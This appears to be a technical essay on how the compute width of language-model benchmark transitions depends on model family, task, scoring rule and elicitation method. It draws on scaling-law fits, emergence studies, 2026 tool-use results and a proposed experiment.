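Forecasters predict when models will reach a human score by extending a curve fitted to weaker models. This makes sense only if the test stays the same along the curve. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) summarises Owen's fits, which cover 36 model sizes from 11 architectures and five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen predicts each model's loss from its parameter count and the amount of training text. He then converts this loss into the compute that a model with the best balance of the two would need to reach it, and fits an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores.

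Fits to the weaker models predicted the strongest models' scores on whole benchmarks with an average error of 6 percentage points when extrapolating one order of magnitude in training compute. Individual tasks were harder to predict. More than half had errors below 10%, but some had much larger errors.

An error of 6 points matters more at the strong end of the human range, where the curve flattens. For a human who scores 90%, it shifts the training compute at which models match them by 0.3 to 0.5 orders of magnitude if the slope is 1.87, and by 0.7 to 1.2 if the slope is 0.79. The corresponding GSM8K widths were 1.4 and 3.3 orders of magnitude, so the uncertainty in one end is up to about a third of the width.

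Epoch AI's own forecast has a similar spread. It sets the human level on BIG-Bench at 80% and projects that, if trends continue, models will pass that level at around 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 0.9 orders of magnitude higher.

The fits work less well where a curve rises steeply, because the weak models' scores then contain little information about the rise. So the methods that narrow the human range also make it hard to use models that still score near the floor to predict when stronger models will reach it.

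### A boundary that follows the best models

The 98% boundary that Zhang and colleagues estimated is close to the best-method convention. They used it instead of the highest score because a single model may score highest through luck or leaked test questions. For example, one model built on Llama-3.2-1B scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

To test whether the boundary moves as methods improve, the team divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU Pro, the share of newer models below the old boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The best-method human range for these tasks would therefore have changed little between periods.

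At 10^24 FLOP, the boundary on BIG-Bench Hard is 70%, just above the average human rater's 68%, though the two figures may not be based on exactly the same questions.

Mathematics is the main exception. On the hardest level of MATH, more of the newer models scored above the boundary than expected. In tests of another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, the boundary was still rising, mostly at high compute and hardly at all at low compute. This makes the curve steeper. Smaller training runs can then match the strong human's score, while matching the weak human's score takes about as much compute as before, so the range narrows because its upper end falls.

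In a separate fit to model size, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end on these MATH problems, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU Pro. A model of that size could thus go from below the invented weak human to above the strong one. However, newer models of a given size also tend to train on more text, and so use more compute.

The boundary is only partly a best-method measure. It reflects the best further training that developers have found, but not the gains from a better prompt, a longer chain of thought or a search tool, because Zhang and colleagues tested their additional models with the same procedure as the public leaderboard that supplied the rest. The choice of further training matters more on MATH, where base models score far below the boundary, than on MMLU Pro, where they already score close to it. The two conventions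 should therefore give similar ranges on MMLU Pro.

### Tools and thinking effort in 2026

Developers now often publish several scores for one model on one benchmark. These are results in percent on Humanity's Last Exam, which R&D World (2026) compiled from the developers' reports:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4 | 52.2 | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8 | 57.9 | 8.1 |
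| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8 | 64.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0 | 64.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose a weak human would score 45% on this exam and a strong one 60% (these scores are also invented). Under a fixed method without tools, GPT-5.5 scores below the weak human, and none of the four models matches the strong one. Claude Fable 5.1, a later model, exceeds the strong human's score with 60.9%, according to a table from Anthropic that Vellum reproduces. Under the best-method convention, GPT-5.5 scores between the two humans and Mythos Preview scores above the strong one. Which of the two Mythos models scores higher also depends on the convention. The newer one scores 2.2 points higher than the older one without tools and 0.2 points lower with them, although both differences are small for a test of 2,500 questions.

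People outside the companies can't place these models on a compute axis, but they can still compare slopes. From Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, the log-odds rise by 0.37 without tools and by 0.28 with them. The rise with tools is about three quarters as steep, whatever the compute gap between the two models, which would make the human range about 1.3 times as wide.

Chain of thought had the opposite effect on GSM8K. Web search probably narrows the gap between the models because it supplies facts that weaker models lack and stronger ones already know. The estimate is rough, since each score has a standard error of about 1 point and the gap shrinks only from 9.2 to 6.6 points. But the gap also narrows in Anthropic's later table, where the spread across Opus 5, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 falls from 4.3 points without tools to 1.4 with them.

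"With tools" is a loose description. For Mythos Preview, it meant web search, fetching web pages, running code and up to 3 million tokens of context, according to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*. Anthropic also blocked sources known to discuss the exam and counted an answer as wrong if the model had found it in one of them. A fixed-method comparison across companies would need all of them to use the same tools, limits and blocked sites, and people would also need a search engine if they were included.

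More thinking effort does not always raise the score, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 first stated that Fable 5 did best at "max" effort on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated vending-machine business, but was later corrected to "high" effort. Under the best-method convention, a tester therefore has to run every effort level and keep the highest score. On a noisy test, this favours models with more settings, because one of the runs is more likely to be lucky.

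Both conventions also have to settle how to score refusals. In independent tests described in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam and refused 9% of the questions. Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools. Counting 9% of the questions as failures would lower the score of a model at that level by about 5 points, enough to account for the difference, though the tests may have differed in other ways. It would also cap the score at 91%, so no amount of training compute would bring the model level with a human who scores higher than that.

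## Does the width describe the model, the task or the way the model is tested?

A transition width describes a combination of a model family, a task and a way of testing. PaLM's width on GSM8K is 5.6 orders of magnitude with direct answers and 2.4 with chain of thought. The same models were tested both ways, so the width can't depend on the models alone. Some abilities do still appear suddenly inside a network, however they are scored.

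### One loss threshold for several tests

The best evidence that the width describes the model comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved every 43 billion tokens. On MMLU, GSM8K and two similar tests in Chinese, all three sizes scored no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Scores from the three sizes followed a single curve when plotted against loss, but on most tests they did not when plotted against compute.

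If four tests in two languages share a threshold, something probably changes in the network around that point. But the thresholds differed in OpenLLaMA, where Snell and colleagues found elbows at a loss of 1.81 nats for MMLU and 1.98 for GSM8K. If loss falls with compute as it did for Llama 2, that gap is about 0.7 orders of magnitude of compute.

Du and colleagues also used only one kind of prompt per test. A prompt can raise a model's score without changing its pretraining loss. The loss threshold of 2.2 for GSM8K already includes the benefit of chain of thought, because all the GSM8K prompts used it. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. The two copies of Llama-2 that Elhady's team trained on Basque predicted Basque text equally well, but only one had a jump in its multiple-choice scores.

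Even if accuracy depended only on loss, its width in compute would depend on how quickly loss falls. Suppose that loss follows

loss = 1.7 + 0.5 × (C/10^22)^(−α)

where C is training compute, and that accuracy completes 10% of its climb at a loss of 2.1 and 90% at 1.9. Between those points the part of the loss above 1.7 halves, which takes log10(2)/α orders of magnitude. That is 2.0 orders if α is 0.15 and 3.0 if α is 0.10. A better training recipe can therefore narrow the transition without changing how accuracy depends on loss.

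### What patching attention heads shows

A transformer's attention heads compute how much each token draws on earlier tokens. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how attention patterns change when an ability appears. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and compared ten training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. The tasks were simple, such as copying a string of numbers or continuing a numbered list.

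In each run that learned a task, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied from run to run. Larger models learned the tasks earlier on average, and some of the smallest never learned to copy.

The team then took the first saved copy of a model that could do a task and the copy saved just before it. They gave both the same prompt, recorded the later copy's attention patterns, and inserted them into the earlier copy. Replacing the patterns for up to 16 heads recovered most of the difference in performance and let the earlier copy do the task without any change to its parameters.

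This result mainly supports the view that the jump is a real change in the model, rather than better elicitation of an ability it already had. The patterns came from a model that had already learned them, and the earlier copy could use the right pattern once it had it but did not produce it. The result also shows that much of what the model needed for the task was in place beforehand. The experiment does not test whether some prompt could have made the earlier copy form the pattern by itself.

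Patching also made the ability appear only one saved copy earlier, or 1,000 training steps out of 143,000. The team chose the 16 heads because they raised the probability of the right answer to that same prompt, which favours a large effect. The task was copying numbers, which is very different from solving a word problem.

### Sudden in one run, gradual on average

We can't infer the width of a scaling curve from a jump in one training run. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models with hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that couldn't. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

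Suppose that a successful training run scores 80% and a failed one scores 0%, and that the chance of success at four increasing model sizes is 10%, 35%, 65% and 90%. The average scores are then 8%, 28%, 52% and 72%. A researcher who trains one model per size might see 0%, 0%, 80% and 80%, and report a much narrower transition. Most of the scaling curves used to measure the widths in the earlier sections have one run per size.

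The split can also depend on the test. Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and trained them on news text mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, one group scored near 0% because they failed to answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The groups remained distinct under a smooth score based on the probability of the answer. The difference between the copies was real, but much of it was in whether they could use the required format, so a test in another format might not have revealed it.

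A benchmark score is also an average over questions. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples of one task at different times. If every question had its own sharp threshold, a benchmark's width would be the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of those thresholds. This is the strongest argument that the width describes the task. Chain of thought would then narrow the GSM8K transition by lowering the thresholds of harder questions more than those of easier ones.

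The task affects the threshold too. In another experiment, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to predict rows of coloured cells, where each cell's next colour depends on the current colours of that cell and its two neighbours. Under the same rule, the models took longer to start improving when the rows were longer. With 512 cells per row, they made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the team biased the attention heads towards the right cells, the models learned the same task almost immediately.

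Averaging may also explain why large surveys find no jumps. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found gradual changes on all twelve. Pooling models from many families with different thresholds smooths the average even if every family has a steep curve.

### How much can the scoring explain?

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps come from the scoring rule. Over 92% of the emergent abilities Wei listed for BIG-Bench appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. One requires the output to match the answer exactly, and the other requires the correct option to have the highest probability.

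The team then rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems. As model size increased, performance on four-digit addition jumped when every digit had to be right, but improved smoothly when the score was the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. Adding more test questions also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was above zero.

Their explanation starts from the chance that a single token is right. In a model with N parameters, they take it to be

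p = e^(−(c/N)^b)

where c and b are positive constants. If an answer has L tokens and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. That equals

e^(−L × (c/N)^b)

which is the original formula with c multiplied by L^(1/b). A longer answer therefore shifts the whole curve to the right by log10(L)/b orders of magnitude and leaves its width unchanged. Here are some values for b = 0.5 and c = 10^8:

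| Parameters | One token right | Five tokens right |
|---|---|---|
| 10^8 | 37% | 1% |
| 10^9 | 73% | 21% |
| 10^10 | 90% | 61% |
| 10^11 | 97% | 85% |

Both curves are 2.7 orders of magnitude wide. The second looks more like emergence because the flat part at the bottom has moved into the range of models tested. (With the same amount of training text for every model, compute grows in proportion to size, so the shift and width are the same in compute.)

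If the reliability of each token follows a logistic curve instead, all-or-nothing scoring narrows the transition only slightly. As in the step model for chain of thought, the width shrinks as the answer gets longer but never falls below 3.1/k. So under either formula, the scoring mostly determines where the rise begins. The scoring also can't explain why chain of thought halves the width on GSM8K, because the tester marks only the final answer with or without chain of thought.

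Several groups have found jumps that remain under smooth scoring. Du and colleagues found the threshold on MMLU using the probability of the correct option, and Snell and colleagues found one on MMLU and CommonsenseQA using a similar measure. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which a different Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a certain share of biographies, models memorised almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. The transition was also sharp when measured by loss.

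Smooth scores can also be misleading. On questions with four options, a model that always answers A with certainty gets a Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives every option a probability of 25% gets 0.75, where lower is better. A model that changes from the first strategy to the second halves its score without learning anything about the questions. Du and colleagues suspect a similar problem in the 2023 results for LaMDA, where the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They think only the largest model did better than giving every option equal probability.

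Schaeffer later qualified the case for smooth scores. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues tracked individual questions across five model families. On ARC-Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) on about 90% of questions. When they measured the right answer's probability relative to the other options, only 40% of questions had such a strong correlation, and the Brier score was no better. The correlation weakens because the probabilities of the wrong options change with compute too. If the right answer's probability rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong answer's rises from 1% to 6%, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one.

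Partial credit may also measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where an answer of 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000. Boaz Barak's 2023 reply on the blog Windows on Theory, *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares all-or-nothing scoring to a one-metre hurdle. An athlete's jump height improves steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are similar, because one wrong step in a long argument can ruin the result.

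The 2023 paper leaves open whether language models can have emergent abilities, but disputes that some of the reported ones are real. It also raises the risk of chance findings. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores and about 10 model families. With nearly 90,000 possible combinations, a few would probably show a jump by accident.

### Does help from outside only shift the curve?

The results so far suggest a simple hypothesis. Help that someone supplies from outside, such as a hint, might mostly shift a curve, while a method that the model has to carry out itself, such as chain of thought, might also steepen it. The evidence is mixed:

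| Method and test | Who does the extra work | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|
| Logit mixing, GSM8K | a stronger model | no sign of any |
| Partly hidden solutions, several tests | shared | at most moderate |
| Task fine-tuning, OpenLLaMA | supplied in training | unknown, since the formula assumes one slope |
| Task fine-tuning, MMLU, many families | supplied in training | shallower |
| One solved example, GPT-3 addition | shared | steeper |
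| Web search, Humanity's Last Exam | shared | somewhat shallower |
| Chain of thought, GSM8K | the tested model | about twice as steep |
| Chain of thought, ASDiv | the tested model | almost none |

The contrast between logit mixing and chain of thought on GSM8K is the best support for the hypothesis. Separate fits to each curve were no more accurate than the joint law of van Adrichem and colleagues for logit mixing, but they were slightly more accurate for masking and truncation, where the model has to use the hint. We would expect this if these hints changed the slope, although the error alone does not show whether they made it steeper or shallower.

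This support is weaker than it looks, because the joint law and Snell and colleagues' formula for fine-tuning both assume a common slope. Fitting them therefore can't reveal a difference in slope, although a good fit limits how large that difference can be.

The counterexamples suggest that what matters is how the benefit changes with scale, not who does the work. Suppose that a method is worth G orders of magnitude to a model that can use it fully, and that a model at compute level x gets a share u(x) of that benefit. Then the gain is G × u(x), and the curve becomes

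1 + G × u′(x)

times as steep, where u′ is the increase in that share per order of magnitude. If G is 2 and the share rises from 0 to 1 over two orders of magnitude, the slope doubles over that range. Beyond it, every model gets the full benefit and the shift is parallel.

This version fits most of the table. Logit mixing works even for weak models, so the share hardly changes. Small GPT-3 models gain less from a solved example than large ones, so the example makes the curve steeper. On ASDiv, chain of thought adds little at any model size. The curve becomes shallower when larger models can do the task without the help, as with fine-tuning on MMLU and probably with web search.

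If this is right, chain of thought should steepen the curve less in a family whose smallest models already write usable reasoning. Testing the small models of 2025 and 2026 with and without reasoning, at many levels of compute, would be a good way to check.

### A width belongs to a combination

The simplest way to separate the influences would be to give each one a fixed shift:

log-odds of a right answer = k × (x − family − task − method)

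Here "family", "task" and "method" are how far each one shifts the curve. If the formula were correct, every transition would have the same width, 4.4/k, and a researcher could measure each shift once and add them up. But chain of thought roughly doubles the slope on GSM8K and leaves it almost unchanged on ASDiv, so neither a single shift nor a single slope for the method can describe both tasks.

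On the relational view, a width is a property of a model family, a task and an elicitation method together, much as a boiling point depends on both the liquid and the pressure. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues treated emergence as a property of a "task-metric-model family" triplet. The elicitation method is a fourth item, which they held fixed along with the outputs.

On the relational view, a method's effect on the slope varies between tasks. This claim could be wrong, so the view adds something to the general point that every measurement depends on its conditions. If future fits found one slope for every task and method, the view would be unnecessary for widths, though thresholds would still vary.

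On some tests, even the ranking of weak models can depend on how many attempts each model gets, so a comparison needs to state that number. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on their questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They ranked the models by average score, then again by counting a question as solved if any of several attempts was right. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 with 5 attempts and 0.05 with 50. On AIME, the two rankings of a similar set of models agreed throughout.

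### Should the best method define ability?

Defining a model's ability as the highest score that any known method gets from it avoids the need to choose one method. This definition suits someone who wants to know what a model could do with skilled prompting, and it prevents a poor prompt from hiding an ability. But the best-elicitation curve follows whichever method scores highest at each level of training compute, so its width may differ from that of every individual method's curve.

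In this invented example, two methods are compared on a test with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. Direct answering has a midpoint at 10^24 FLOP and a slope k of 1, which gives a width of 4.4 orders of magnitude. Chain of thought has a midpoint at 10^23.5 FLOP and a slope of 3, which gives a width of 1.5 orders of magnitude.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Direct | Chain of thought | Better of the two |
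|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 12% | 1% | 12% |
| 10^22.5 | 18% | 5% | 18% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 18% | 27% |
| 10^23.25 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 10^23.5 | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 10^24 | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 10^24.5 | 62% | 95% | 95% |

The curves for direct answering and chain of thought cross at 10^23.25 FLOP. Just below that point, the higher of the two scores rises by 22 points per order of magnitude of compute, and just above it by 65. Neither method's own curve bends there, and nothing special happens in the models at that scale. The higher score reaches 10% at 10^21.8 FLOP with direct answering and 90% at 10^24.2 FLOP with chain of thought, so the width is 2.4 orders of magnitude.

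Suppose someone finds a better way to write the reasoning, with the same slope of 3 and a midpoint one order of magnitude lower. The width of the best curve then falls from 2.4 to 1.5. If they instead find a better way to answer directly, with a slope of 1 and a midpoint at 10^23 FLOP, the low end of the curve moves further than the high end and the width grows to 3.4. A new method can never lower the best-elicitation curve, but it can make the transition narrower or wider without anyone training a new model.

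The definition also needs to limit fine-tuning and the number of attempts. With enough fine-tuning data, the tester teaches the task instead of revealing an ability, and with enough attempts, a model may get an answer right by luck. A usable definition would therefore specify the date, the permitted methods, the amount of further training and the compute allowed per answer. The best-elicitation curve would still depend on the models, the task and the method, but the method would take longer to describe.

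### An experiment that would separate the answers

To find out what determines the width, researchers would need to test one model family with several methods at many levels of compute, and fit a separate slope to each curve. The Delphi models are a good start because they share a training recipe and have several random seeds at most levels of compute.

The tests should include arithmetic problems with one, two, four and eight steps, so that the amount of work to write down varies while the subject stays the same. Each model would answer every problem directly and with chain of thought, with and without solved examples, and at several levels of logit mixing. Keeping all the outputs would allow the team to score them both by exact answers and with partial credit. The analysis would then fit

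log-odds of a right answer = k(task, method) × (x − m(task, method))

after correcting for the floor and ceiling. Simpler versions would use one slope for everything, one per task, or one per method. The team would fit each version to some of the compute levels and compare how well it predicts the others.

| What determines the width | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The model family | one slope for all tasks and methods, and a different one in another family |
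| The task | slopes differ between tasks but not between methods |
| The scoring | slopes change when the team rescores the same outputs |
| The method | a method changes the slope by the same factor on every task |
| The combination | a method's effect on the slope varies with the task and family |

Such an experiment could detect fairly small differences. With three seeds at each of six compute levels, spread evenly over two orders of magnitude of the rise, each slope would have a standard error of about 0.1 if models with different seeds vary by 0.3 in log-odds. The difference between two independently estimated slopes would have a standard error of about 0.15, so slopes of 2 and 2.5 would be more than three standard errors apart. The existing hint fits are barely precise enough to distinguish those slopes.

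The same design would test the hypothesis about outside help. If the hypothesis is right, the slope should stay the same as logit mixing increases and grow when the model writes its own reasoning, especially on problems with many steps. Repeating the tests on a second model family with different training text would show how much of the result is specific to the first family.

GSM8K itself would be a poor choice for the current Delphi models, because nearly all of the rise without hints falls between the last two compute levels. Including it would require new models between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP and several more above 10^23.
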